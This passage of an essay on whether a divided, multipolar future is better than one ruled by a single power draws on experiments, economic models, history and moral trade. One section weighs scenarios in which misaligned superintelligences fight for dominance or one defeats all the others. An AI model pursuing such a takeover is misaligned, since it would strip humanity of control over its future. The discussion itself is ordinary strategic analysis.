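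Jedlička therefore expects several branching paths instead of one worldwide decline. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls companies more tightly, so each may adopt AI at a different speed and in different parts of life. Early decisions could also make these differences last. For example, a country that built its public services around human staff might find it expensive to replace them later.

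These are good reasons to doubt that competition would wear away values smoothly and uniformly, but the historical examples also show that resistance has limits. The machine-breakers did not stop the machines, and a strike in one country doesn't bind companies in another. Branching helps only if the slower branches survive, which brings back the fourth step of Bostrom's argument. If restrictions on AI held a region's growth at 2 per cent while a rival that started equally rich grew at 3, the region would still have 27 per cent of their combined wealth after a century, and it might use that time to strengthen its defences or negotiate common limits. If AI raised the rival's growth to 12 per cent, the region's share would fall to 27 per cent in just over ten years.

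## Do separate societies correct one another's mistakes?

Societies that take different paths can learn from one another. If Europe and the United States adopt AI at different speeds, for example, each can see how the other's choice turned out. Bostrom lists several ways other states limit the damage when one state goes wrong. If a state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, its competitors may overtake it, invade or intervene. Some of its people may emigrate, foreign science and technology may filter in, and more successful neighbours may inspire reform or revolution. None of this could happen under a bad singleton, because there would be no independent states outside it.

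Divided Germany shows how these checks work and how a government can delay them. About 2.7 million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and 1961, when the East German government built the Berlin Wall to keep the rest in. West German television still reached most East German homes. When Hungary opened its border in 1989, people began leaving again, and a little over a year later East Germany no longer existed. North Korea has blocked emigration and outside information much more thoroughly, and its government has survived.

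Separate societies also correct mistakes that weaken a state more reliably than they correct cruelty. A state that ruins its economy becomes poor and vulnerable, but one that efficiently oppresses a minority may never fall behind. If every state makes the same mistake, none has a better neighbour to copy. A single government can compare policies within its own territory, as China did when it opened Shenzhen to markets and foreign investment in 1980 before extending similar reforms elsewhere. But the ruler can end such experiments at any time.

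### What small groups find and large ones miss

Neighbouring societies can correct one another only if they have tried different things, and contact tends to make them alike. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, measured this trade-off with 144 students who played a computer game about curing a virus. In each of 72 trials, a student mixed three ingredients, chosen at first from six. Two of the 56 mixtures possible at the start each unlocked a new ingredient, which began one of two separate lines of invention, A or B. The best mixture at each step unlocked the next ingredient on that line. After the third step, players could go further only by combining the two lines.

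In twelve groups of six, every player saw the others' results after each trial. Another twelve groups each consisted of three pairs, and for the first 36 trials players saw only their partner's results. After that, players occasionally visited another pair for three trials.

| | Everyone sees everyone | Three pairs with occasional visits |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the third step on line A | 6 of 12 groups | 11 of 12 groups |
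| Reached the third step on line B | 4 of 12 groups | 8 of 12 groups |
| Reached it on both lines | none | 7 of 12 groups |

All seven groups in the bottom row later combined the lines. If the type of group made no difference, all seven successes would fall in the right-hand column about once in 440 times. The fully connected groups did better at first, because players quickly copied anyone who found a useful ingredient. But they reached their best result after 35 trials on average, and by then the other line looked worse than what they already had.

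Five of the divided groups failed to reach the third step on both lines. In three of them, all three pairs followed the same line. That is what we would expect by chance, since three pairs choosing at random between two lines will all choose the same one a quarter of the time. With ten pairs, this would happen only once in 512 times. In the other two groups, the pairs started on different lines, but some gave up the less rewarding one after contact with the others. Separation therefore has to produce enough different attempts and last long enough for them to mature.

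Derex and Boyd designed the game so that progress required combining two lines, so we can't learn from it how often real progress requires this. The players also couldn't forget anything, whereas small, isolated communities can lose skills when the few people who have them die. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) added this danger in a simulation of 600 people who invented things, made errors when copying others and sometimes visited other groups. To improve an invention of complexity *C*, a person had to know at least *C*ʳ different things. A higher *r* means progress depends more on knowledge from other lines of invention.

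| *r* | Things a person must know to improve an invention of complexity 5 | Most successful division of the 600 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | One group |
| 1.3 | about 8 | 5 groups of 120 |
| 1.6 | about 13 | 10 groups of 60 |

Sixty groups of ten never did best, because groups that small couldn't preserve complex inventions. Dividing people into ten groups helped less when visits were more frequent, because the groups became alike before they had produced anything different.

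Some evidence from outside the laboratory fits a similar pattern. According to the review *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, the BaYaka, hunter-gatherers in central Africa, use 32 medicinal plants, but researchers found nobody who knew all of them. The review suggests that such a culture accumulates more readily when camps hold partly separate knowledge and occasionally exchange it. The BaYaka fit that account, though we can't tell from observing one society whether the separation caused the accumulation.

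### When faster sharing is better

*Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving* (2014) describes a 2007 simulation in which David Lazer and Allan Friedman found a similar advantage for slow communication. The problem had many local peaks, which are solutions that no small change can improve even though better ones exist. The simulated people copied a neighbour who was doing better. If no neighbour was, they tried small changes of their own. Well-connected groups improved faster, but their members soon gathered on the same peak. Poorly connected groups explored more peaks and did better in the long run.

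Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found the reverse with real people in *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012). They ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 searched for the best solution to a complex problem. Groups whose networks spread information faster scored higher, even on a problem that should have favoured slow networks.

This result is somewhat uncertain. He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, reanalysed 232 of the games. If each game counts as a separate piece of evidence, a difference this large would arise by luck about 1 time in 100. But Mason and Watts used only eight networks, and if each network counts once, the figure rises to about 8 in 100. *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving* also reports that the fast networks had no significant advantage in finding the best solution.

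Derex and Boyd attribute the disagreement to the kind of problem being solved. Mason and Watts's players searched a map for the highest payoff and could jump to any point in one move, so a group stuck on a poor peak could easily leave. But an inventor can't build a steam engine without first having good metalworking. How people copy also matters. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) found in simulations that slow networks do better when people copy the most successful person they know, and fast networks do better when people copy the most common solution.

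Real people can also do better in slow networks. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* reports 16 data science competitions in which participants could improve their own solution in small steps or adopt someone else's whole solution. The slow networks did better every time. But people in contact can also work together instead of just copying. In the model of *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), groups whose members only copied one another often did worse than people working alone, while groups whose members worked out new solutions together did best when well connected. Groups could get the benefits of both by collaborating first and copying later.

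| Separation helps more when | Fast sharing helps more when |
|---|---|
| The problem has many local peaks | Small improvements lead to the best answer |
| Each step depends on earlier ones | People can easily switch to a different answer |
| People copy whoever is doing best | People copy the majority or work out new answers together |
| Each group can preserve what it knows | Small groups would forget what they know |

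Fast sharing suits vaccines, because once trials show one works, other countries gain little by inventing it again. An economic system is closer to the left-hand column, since its parts depend on one another and governments tend to copy the richest countries. But nobody has run these experiments on countries, and most countries contain more variety than a pair of students.

Separation also helps little if everyone starts in the same place. He and colleagues had 16 copies of one AI model play a version of Mason and Watts's game. The copies chose the exact centre of the map in 7,677 of 7,680 opening moves. Adding one sentence that told them to start at random raised their average payoff by 9.4 points out of 100, while the choice of network changed it by less than 3 points. They tested only one language model on one simple game, but communities that all began with the same AI adviser might have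 a similar problem.

### Giving up too soon

The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed that separation can help even when there are only two options. In his model, scientists know how well an old treatment works but are unsure about a new one, which is slightly better. Each scientist uses whichever treatment currently looks better and shares the results with her contacts. If early results for the new treatment happen to be poor and everyone hears about them, everyone may drop it, and then nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake. When scientists have fewer contacts, some don't hear about the poor results and keep testing. Zollman found that these communities settled on the better treatment more often, though they took longer.

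Suppose an old treatment cures half of patients and a new one cures 60 per cent. A laboratory tries the new treatment and drops it if it cures fewer than five of the first ten patients, which happens about 17 per cent of the time. If four other laboratories hear of this result and drop the treatment too, the whole field has the same 17 per cent chance of losing it. If all five run their own trials before comparing results, the chance that they all drop it is about one in 8,000.

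Zollman's historical example is stomach ulcers. In 1954, a study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria might cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the 1980s and received a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing it was right.

The disagreement has to be temporary, because a community that never agrees can't use what it has learned. Zollman found that stubborn scientists can also keep a good idea from being abandoned, but that a community of scientists who are both stubborn and poorly connected may take far too long to agree. Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that having fewer contacts helps only when the problem is hard, because there are few scientists, the studies are small or the options are nearly equal. On easier problems, scientists get enough good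 evidence to correct for misleading early results. Comparing countries seems to be a hard problem in this sense, because there are fewer than 200 countries and each differs from the others in many ways.

### Did division make Europe rich?

Europe is the best-known historical example for this argument. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that Europe's later growth depended on no empire replacing Rome's. With many competing rulers, nobody could suppress an idea or a trade everywhere. The Inquisition banned Galileo from publishing, so his last major book came out in Leiden, in the Dutch Republic, in 1638. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in France in 1685, perhaps 200,000 Protestants took their skills to other countries. When the Chinese court ended Admiral Zheng He's ocean voyages in the 1430s, there was no rival Chinese ruler to continue them.

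Jared Diamond made a similar argument in *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, in a line that Derex and colleagues quote: "If one state did not pursue some particular innovation, another did". Diamond adds that Europe's natural barriers were high enough to prevent political unification but didn't stop ideas from crossing. The economic historian Joel Mokyr stresses the letters and books that scholars exchanged across borders. If Diamond and Mokyr are right, Europe had the partial isolation that worked best in Derex's simulation.

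Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues built a model to explain why Europe stayed divided while China unified. They cut the map into small cells, made each one an independent state, and let neighbouring states conquer each other. Rough terrain made conquest harder, and good farmland gave a state more resources. China tended to unify in the simulations, while Europe stayed divided. Either terrain or farmland alone was enough to produce this difference. Farmland mattered because northern China has a large, fertile core from which one state could expand. The model helps explain Europe's division, but it doesn't test whether that division made Europe rich.

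Any benefit came with terrible wars. The Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648 may have reduced the Holy Roman Empire's population by a fifth or more, and the two world wars killed tens of millions of people. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth argue that war helped raise European incomes before industrialisation, because war and the diseases it spread left more land for each survivor. Competition also led European states to develop better ships and guns, which they used to conquer people on other continents. But political unity did not guarantee peace. The Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in China between 1850 and 1864, probably killed at least 20 million people.

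It is also hard to infer much from the Industrial Revolution because it began only once, in Britain, and historians have also credited British coal, overseas colonies and many other causes. India was politically divided for much of its history but did not industrialise first. Europe had been divided for more than a thousand years before its growth took off, so division alone can't explain the timing. Derex and colleagues accept that many other factors probably contributed. The thesis is plausible as part of the explanation, but it is weak evidence about whether the benefits of division would outweigh its dangers today, because no seventeenth-century king had weapons that could destroy the whole continent.

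### Cultural drift

Hanson fears that the world is losing the variety this kind of correction needs. As *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarises his reasoning, competition between cultures improves them more than changes within a culture do. Over the last few centuries, many local cultures have merged into a few large ones, and war and famine now destroy fewer of those that remain. Cultures keep changing, but there is now much less selection against harmful changes. In *Culture-Oriented History*, Hanson adds that chance largely decides which rival movement wins inside a culture, so a culture that starts out well adapted will on average become less so.

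Suppose each culture has a 10 per cent chance per century of adopting some harmful custom that it can't give up. The chance that a culture avoids the custom for ten centuries is then about 35 per cent. Out of 100 independent cultures, about 35 would still be free of it, and they could spread as the others declined. With only three cultures, the chance that all of them have adopted it is 28 per cent, and with a single culture it is 65 per cent.

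Hanson's main example is falling birth rates. If women everywhere had 1.4 children on average, each generation would be about two thirds the size of the last, and after ten generations the population would be less than 2 per cent of its original size. But long before that, groups with large families would make up much of the population. The Amish in North America have been doubling in number about every 20 years. Selection would therefore correct the decline, though slowly and in favour of whoever had the most children.

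A deeper objection is that the cultures Hanson calls adaptive, those that survive and spread, aren't necessarily good to live in. A culture might spread because it conquers its neighbours or keeps girls out of school so that they have more children. Selection between cultures has also worked largely through famine, disease and war. The Great Andamanese lost most of their people after the British arrived, but this doesn't show that their way of life was a mistake. This kind of selection is weaker now, which is one of the best things about the modern world, even if it lets some harmful customs last longer.

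It's also unclear how far cultures have merged. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev compared surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that the countries' values had moved further apart, especially on tolerance and self-expression. People may watch the same films and use the same phones while disagreeing more about how to live. This counts against the idea of a single world culture, but it doesn't refute Hanson, who is also concerned with customs that such surveys don't measure.

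Societies can also correct a mistake before the cultures responsible for it die out. Companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and drivers almost everywhere came to use leaded petrol, although it poisoned the air. Japan stopped selling it for cars in the 1980s, other countries followed as the evidence of harm grew, and Algeria was the last to stop, in 2021. The correction took about a century, but it would probably have taken longer if no country could have acted until all agreed.

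## What is gained or lost if the future is divided among different values?

Countries could learn from one another about leaded petrol because they agreed that poisoning people was bad. Societies with different values may not agree on what counts as a mistake. Each may use its part of the future for things the others find worthless or even terrible. Whether dividing the future is better than letting one set of values decide everything depends partly on how much good a small share of the future can do.

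### A sure tenth or a one in ten chance of everything?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a thought experiment to explain why they prefer a multipolar outcome. Suppose each new superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned with humanity's values. If one defeats all the others, there is a 10 per cent chance that it is aligned, whereas if a large population survives, about a tenth of its members will be. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would be more likely to survive alongside the large population, because some of its members would take humanity's side.

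The answer is less clear if we ask how good the future would be rather than only whether people survive. Let *s* be the share of all resources that aligned AIs control, and let *V*(*s*) be the value of the resulting future, with *V*(0) = 0 and *V*(1) = 1. If a single winner has a 10% chance of being aligned, the expected value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. If the future is divided and aligned AIs control 10% of resources, its value is *V*(0.1), which depends on how value grows with the share.

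| How value grows | Single winner | Divided future | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the share: *V* = *s* | 0.1 | 0.1 | Neither |
| With diminishing returns: *V* = √*s* | 0.1 | 0.32 | Divided future |
| Only above a minimum: *V* = 1 if *s* is at least a quarter, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 0 | Single winner |

Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive and live well would see diminishing returns from a larger share, since a tenth of the galaxy would be more than enough for that. A minimum share might matter if the aligned AIs needed a quarter of all power to stop the others from doing something disastrous. Value could also grow faster than the share. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines an agent who thinks that the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. For that agent, a tenth of all matter would be worth only a hundredth as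 much as all of it, so a one-in-ten chance of getting everything would be better than a guaranteed tenth. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

The table assumes that the aligned tenth can keep its share. If value is proportional to the share, any chance of losing it makes a single winner the better bet. With diminishing returns, the divided future remains better until the chance of losing the whole share reaches about 68 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that people could die as bystanders in a long war between AIs, and that a high enough risk of such a war would make the one-time gamble on a single winner safer. But an aligned minority could have more influence than its size suggests if it joined a coalition, as small states often do.

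Dividing the future among many AIs reliably leaves about a tenth of it to aligned ones only if their chances of alignment are also independent. If each AI has a one-in-ten chance of being aligned, the chance that none is aligned is 35 per cent with ten independent AIs and about one in 38,000 with a hundred. But if every developer used the same training method, and it worked for all of them or none, there would be a 90 per cent chance that no AI was aligned, however many there were. The divided world would then be as likely to have no aligned AI as a world with a single winner, and it would also carry a risk of war. Rival AI models already share many of their mistakes, so the aligned tenth is much less certain than the law of large numbers suggests.

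### Futures between the best and the worst

Bostrom has proposed that people who want to do the most good should maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, a rule of thumb he calls "Maxipok". The rule makes most sense if nearly every possible future is either close to the best or close to worthless, an assumption that Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) calls Dichotomy. One argument for the assumption is that the best use of resources might produce thousands of times as much value as ordinary uses, so any future without it would be close to worthless.

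Forethought is undecided about that argument, but says that even if it is right, dividing the future among different values undermines Dichotomy. Different groups may end up owning different parts of space, and perhaps only some will use their parts in the best way. If those groups own 30 per cent of the resources, the future is worth about 30 per cent of the best possible one. Raising their share to 31 per cent would then be a large gain, even though it wouldn't prevent a catastrophe.

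Forethought also gives an example, with invented numbers, in which following Maxipok leads to the wrong choice. A world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero. But it would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, making all of future civilisation 5 per cent less valuable. The expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. The government would be worth having if it removed a risk greater than 5 per cent.

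One objection raised in discussion of the paper is that dividing the future among very many groups would bring Dichotomy back. Suppose the groups have equal shares, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of using its share well. With five groups, the share used well could easily be zero, 20 or 40 per cent. With 10,000 groups, it would almost certainly be between 9 and 11 per cent. All the futures that lasted until the division would then be about equally good, so the most important thing would be to survive until then. Luck does average out over many groups, but people might still be able to change the 10 per cent chance itself, for example by influencing what the founders of all the groups believe.

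Another objection is that most lasting departures from the best path would destroy more than nine tenths of the future's value, and so would count as existential catastrophes. Maxipok could then still be a good guide in most cases, which is all a rule of thumb has to be. Rival governments may also find it easier to agree not to end the world than to agree on whose values should shape it. Both points support continuing to prioritize survival, but neither shows that a future divided between a few groups has to be nearly perfect or nearly worthless.

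### Trading with people who disagree

Groups with different values can also make deals that leave each better off by its own standards. In *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015), Victoria cares most about animals and Paul cares most about poverty. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Neither would have done this without the deal, but each thinks the deal makes the world better.

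The same thing could happen on a much larger scale. Suppose two groups settle a region with 100 living planets and 100 bright stars. One group, the gardeners, loves wild nature and values each planet at 9 and each star at 1. The other group, the builders, wants energy to run happy digital minds, so it values each star at 9 and each planet at 1. Owning the whole region would be worth 1,000 to either group.

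| | Gardeners' score | Builders' score |
|---|---|---|
| Each owns half the planets and half the stars | 500 | 500 |
| They fight, with equal chances of winning everything | 500 on average | 500 on average |
| The gardeners take the planets and the builders take the stars | 900 | 900 |

A small group can gain proportionally even more. If the gardeners started with only 10 planets and 10 stars, they would score 100. Exchanging each star for one planet would raise this to 180. If the builders gave eight planets for each star, the gardeners would score 810, and the builders would still gain slightly, scoring 910 instead of 900. The exchange rate depends on bargaining power, and Tomasik accepts that compromises reflect power rather than fairness.

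In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine that most people want to turn the Milky Way into a pleasant society by ordinary standards, while a minority of utilitarians want to create as much happiness as possible, no matter where. If the minority takes the other galaxies, both groups get nearly everything they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to make such trades easier by finding deals and writing unbreakable contracts. In his summary of the essay, MacAskill calls partial moral agreement combined with trade the most likely way to get close to the best future.

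Distance could make these deals hard to enforce. Tomasik calculates that if delegates from across the local supercluster of galaxies travelled as radio signals to a meeting at its centre, getting there and sending back the result would take about 110 million years. Even within the Milky Way, a round of talks would take about 100,000 years. A group could break its promise long before anyone found out. Tomasik therefore suggests making the main deals before anyone leaves, or settling each galaxy with a mixture of groups that can keep one another in check. Either could fail if the settlers' values changed over millions of years.

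### When everyone wants the same stars

Trade helps much less if the groups want as much as possible of the same thing. Suppose a second group of builders replaced the gardeners, and they also valued stars at 9 but wanted to run a different kind of mind on them. Then no exchange of stars and planets could make both groups better off. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this situation may become common, because very rich people will already have satisfied the desires that limited wealth can satisfy.

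Two such groups could still gain if one use of resources satisfied both. A group that cares only about happiness and one that cares mainly about wisdom might build a society whose members are both happy and wise. But Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that even a perfect combination would only double what two equal groups could achieve separately. A hundredfold gain would require a use of resources nearly ideal for a hundred different sets of values, which probably doesn't exist.

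Much larger gains are possible if everyone shares a weak preference for the same thing. In Forethought's example, a million people each own a distant galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves or with happy civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations at 1 and a galaxy of happy civilisations at a thousandth, whoever owns it. They don't care about anyone else's simulations. Each person therefore gets 1 if everyone chooses simulations, but 1,000 if everyone chooses happy civilisations, because they value all million galaxies at a thousandth each.

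Each person would do even better by breaking the agreement. Someone who kept simulating themselves while the other 999,999 cooperated would get about 1,001. Without a way to make people contribute, everyone has a reason to choose simulations. Forethought concludes that power should be spread widely, because a single owner of all the galaxies would also choose simulations. But it warns against millions of independent societies that nobody can tax. It favours a government that taxes people to pay for the shared goods they vote for.

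This is a strong argument for giving many people a say, but it supports dividing votes and wealth more than dividing sovereignty. It also depends on people's tastes. Someone who always spent a tenth of their wealth on shared goods, for instance, wouldn't spend more because cooperation made each contribution achieve more.

### Threats

Groups that can bargain can also threaten each other. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he gives her some of his resources. If he gives in, he has less to spend on what he values, and if he refuses, she may carry out the threat so that others believe her next one. Either way, Bob would be better off if Alice didn't exist, whereas a trading partner would have made him better off.

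A small number of such threats could ruin a good future. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a case where people spend 1 per cent of all resources on carrying out the worst possible threats. If bad things count as much as good ones, the future's value is 99 − 1 = 98 per cent of the maximum. If bad things count a hundred times as much, it is 99 − 100 = −1 per cent, which is worse than nothing.

The table shows their view of whether trade could produce a "mostly-great" future, roughly one with most of the value of the best feasible future. The answer depends on which moral view is correct and whether people carry out threats.

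| Correct moral view | Some threats carried out | Threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness has an upper limit, and bad things count about as much as good ones | Likely | Likely |
| Goodness has an upper limit, but bad things count much more | Unlikely | Likely |
| Goodness has an upper limit, and good things can't make up for bad ones | Unlikely | Likely |
| Goodness has no upper limit | Unlikely, unless the groups' aims are unusually compatible | Unlikely, with the same exception |

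Preventing threats therefore matters under most of these views, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that it would be easy. Countries already ban blackmail and threats of violence, but no legal system bans every threat to do something that another person considers terrible. It may be hard to ban them all without also banning ordinary bargaining. A singleton has an advantage because it has no equals to threaten it, and it could punish threats between its subjects. But a cruel singleton could hurt people without threatening them first.

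MacAskill guesses that if humanity survives, the future will on average have 5 to 10 per cent of the value of the best possible one. His estimate leaves out futures full of suffering, which is a large omission. A participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* pointed out that a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value could still be far better than today's world.

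### When nobody can stop an atrocity

The worst outcome in a divided future could be that one community causes terrible suffering and its neighbours cannot stop it. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni calls risks of suffering on a cosmic scale "s-risks". Such suffering might be a side effect of pursuing some other goal, an act of deliberate cruelty, or the result of natural processes. As an example of a side effect, Tomasik describes a company that trains its robots with a very effective method that also makes them suffer.

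As with other local disasters, dividing power makes it more likely that at least one community bases its economy on suffering like this, but less likely that the suffering is everywhere. If each community is as likely to do this as a singleton would be, the average share of the world affected stays the same. Forethought argues that badness has no lower limit, and that a hell ten times as large is plausibly ten times as bad. If so, dividing power doesn't by itself change the expected suffering, and the comparison depends on whether a singleton or a typical community is more likely to become cruel.

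There are good reasons to expect a singleton to be less cruel than many separate communities. It could ban a profitable technology that causes suffering without falling behind rivals. One good set of laws could also protect every being in its territory, whereas separate communities would each need good laws, and people who wanted to do terrible things could found their own. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that superintelligent AI could either cause suffering on an astronomical scale or help prevent it, and that many different value systems share an interest in preventing it.

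How a singleton comes to power affects this comparison. Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) argues that a dictatorship would probably leave out more people's values, including those of people who care about suffering. It also warns that an AI race between hostile nations could lead to a much worse future than careful cooperation would, perhaps ten times worse. Such a race could therefore carry the dangers of a divided world and also end with a careless winner in control.

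Beings who preferred to die might not be able to end their lives, even if they had a right to. This weakens the argument that vast numbers of miserable lives are unlikely because such beings would end them. Prisoners often can't, and farm animals don't have the choice. The owner of a digital mind might be able to restart it whenever it stopped. MacAskill also expects people to train digital beings to approve of their situation, however bad it is, so they might not complain.

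Neighbours sometimes stop an atrocity by force. Vietnam invaded Cambodia at the end of 1978 and overthrew the Khmer Rouge, whose rule had killed well over a million people. Vietnam acted largely because of attacks across its border, but the invasion still ended the mass killing. Vietnam probably wouldn't have invaded if the Khmer Rouge had had nuclear weapons. A strong defence that lets a peaceful community keep its way of life would protect a regime like the Khmer Rouge just as well.

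Neighbours can also pay a community to end an atrocity. In 1817, Britain agreed to pay Spain £400,000, and Spain promised to end its slave trade by 1820. But traders took several hundred thousand more enslaved Africans to Cuba over the following decades, partly because Spanish officials there did little to enforce the ban. Someone who knows how much the neighbours care might also start an atrocity just to be paid to end it. The neighbours could refuse to pay when an atrocity is new, but they would then need another way to stop it.

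## What keeps communities different once they are in contact?

Conquest and economic competition can remove the differences between communities in a divided future. Ordinary contact can too, because people copy their neighbours and often gain by doing what everyone else does. Economists, political scientists and biologists have modelled how contact makes communities alike and what can stop it.

### How one option drives out another

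Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, examined choices with increasing returns, where an option becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. For example, engineers improve a popular engine faster than a rare one, and a popular keyboard has more teachers.

In his model, people choose between technologies A and B one at a time, in random order, and keep what they chose. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but the number of earlier users also counts. With invented numbers, the values might be:

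| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone who prefers A** | 20 + users of A | 10 + users of B |
| **Someone who prefers B** | 10 + users of A | 20 + users of B |

At first everyone chooses their favourite, so A's lead over B is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each choice. Once B is 11 users ahead, even people who prefer A choose B, so B's lead can only grow. The same happens for A if it gets 11 ahead. If they start level, the contest lasts 121 choices on average, and each side is equally likely to win. If A's supporters kept choosing A until B was 22 ahead, A would win two times in three, but chance would still decide any particular contest.

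When technologies compete, the winner need not be the better one, and it is hard to dislodge. Once the gap is large, a small subsidy for the loser has no effect, but a large one may enable it to displace the winner. The direction in which clock hands turn is a clear example, since neither direction is better. A clock of 1433 in Florence cathedral has a hand that turns anticlockwise, but clockmakers had abandoned that convention by about 1550. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that expectations can strengthen the effect, because people choose whatever they think will win.

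Diminishing returns have the opposite effect. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as builders use up the best sites for dams, which makes its competitors more attractive. In Arthur's model, people then choose whichever technology has fallen behind, and both survive. Both can also survive if returns eventually stop increasing. Gaining a million speakers makes a language much more useful if it had only a thousand, but hardly more useful if it already had a billion.

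The model assumes that every user benefits from every other user, however far away. But drivers benefit only when the people they meet on the road keep to the same side, so each island can lock in its own side.

### When a new practice stops at the border

Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, worked out when a new practice can spread through a network of such local contacts. In his model, each person deals with a limited number of others and has to treat them all alike. She adopts the new practice when at least a share *q* of her contacts has done so. If matching on the new practice is worth *w* times as much as matching on the old one, then

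*q* = 1/(1 + *w*).

In the driving example, where matching on the right was worth twice as much as matching on the left, *q* was a third. A better practice has a lower *q*, so fewer people need to have adopted it before the next person will.

Suppose *q* is 0.3, so the new practice is about 2.3 times as good as the old one. A community will resist it if every member has more than 70 per cent of their contacts inside the community. Fewer than 30 per cent are then outside, so nobody reaches the threshold even if everyone outside has adopted the practice. If each member has ten contacts, at least eight must be inside.

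The condition applies to every member, so a high average is not enough. A trader with five foreign contacts out of ten will adopt the new practice. If each of her friends at home has nine other contacts who all keep to the old ways, the rest of the community can keep to them too. But someone who is friends with three such traders also reaches the threshold, and the practice may spread from there.

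In one of Morris's examples, regions are arranged in a row. Each person knows everyone else in their own region and one person in each neighbouring region. A practice that has taken over one region can spread along the whole row only if a person's one contact in a neighbouring region is enough to reach *q*.

| People in each region | Share of a person's contacts in one neighbouring region | How many times better the new practice has to be |
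|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 3 |
| 9 | 10% | 9 |
| 49 | 2% | 49 |

Close-knit communities can keep a worse practice even though each member knows outsiders who have a much better one. This is good for variety but bad for the people stuck with the worse practice.

Morris also proved that if *q* is above one half, a practice cannot spread in this way from a small group to everyone in any network. Below one half, it spreads most easily through overlapping local friendships. One infected traveller can start an outbreak of disease in a distant city, but a traveller with a new custom is usually outnumbered there. Long-distance contacts threaten local customs mainly when each person has many such contacts.

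The boundaries that keep communities different may not be national borders. *Social Connectedness and Local Contagion* (Leister, Zenou and Zhou, 2022) gives a method for dividing a network into communities whose members are equally inclined to adopt something new. Two groups of engineers in different countries could belong to one such community, while their neighbours at home belong to others.

### Too different to influence each other

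Morris treats people's contacts as fixed, but people talk more easily to those who resemble them. Axelrod (1997), in *The Complexity of Cooperation*, built this into a model of culture. Each person has several features, such as language, religion and dress, and each feature can take a number of forms, which he calls traits. People stand on a grid and start with random traits. The model then repeats three steps:

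1. Pick a person at random, and then one of that person's neighbours.
2. Let them interact with a probability equal to the share of features on which they already agree.
3. If they interact, the first person copies one of the neighbour's traits that differs from their own.

In the model, two neighbours who agree on two features out of five interact 40 per cent of the time. After one interaction they agree on three, and their chance of interacting rises to 60 per cent. Neighbours who agree on nothing never interact, so a border between two such cultures is permanent, even though every interaction makes one person more like another. The online tutorial *Model 10* shows a run with 100 people, five features and ten traits per feature. After 100,000 steps, 97 people shared one culture and the other three, in a corner, shared another that differed from it in every feature.

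In Axelrod's model, the number of cultures that survive depends largely on how often neighbours start with nothing in common. With five features and ten possible traits for each, two neighbours have a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of sharing no traits. The chance falls to 33 per cent with five traits per feature, and to 35 per cent with ten features and ten traits for each. More cultures therefore survive when there are more traits per feature, and fewer when there are more features. Fewer also survive when people interact over longer distances. Lanchier (2012), in *The Axelrod model for the dissemination of culture revisited*, proved results for two extreme cases in which people stand in a line. With two features and two traits for each, ever larger stretches of the line come to share one culture. With many more traits than features, the line settles permanently into many small cultures.

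Axelrod was surprised to find that very large territories in his model can have fewer cultures than medium-sized ones. *Culture-area relation in Axelrod's model for culture dissemination* (2009) confirms this for cases with at least three features and fairly few traits. Very large territories probably have fewer cultures because they take longer to settle down, so more of the borders between cultures dissolve before they can become permanent. Above a critical number of traits, the number of cultures instead grows with territory size until it levels off.

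This kind of diversity is fragile. In *Global culture*, Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues let the model settle, changed one trait of one person at random, and let it settle again. If the change gives someone at a border a trait in common with a foreign neighbour, the two start to interact and more of the border may dissolve. After enough of these changes, only one culture was left, even with settings that had previously produced many.

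If random changes are frequent, new ones arrive before the old ones die out, and people remain varied. The critical rate is roughly one change per *N* ln *N* steps, where *N* is the number of people. That is one change in about 20,000 steps for 2,500 people, and one in about 14 million for a million people. A very large population would therefore almost always be varied. But *Binary and Multivariate Stochastic Models of Consensus Formation* points out that this variety is constantly changing and does not consist of fixed cultures side by side. It would therefore be little use to anyone hoping that distinct societies would preserve different institutions for centuries.

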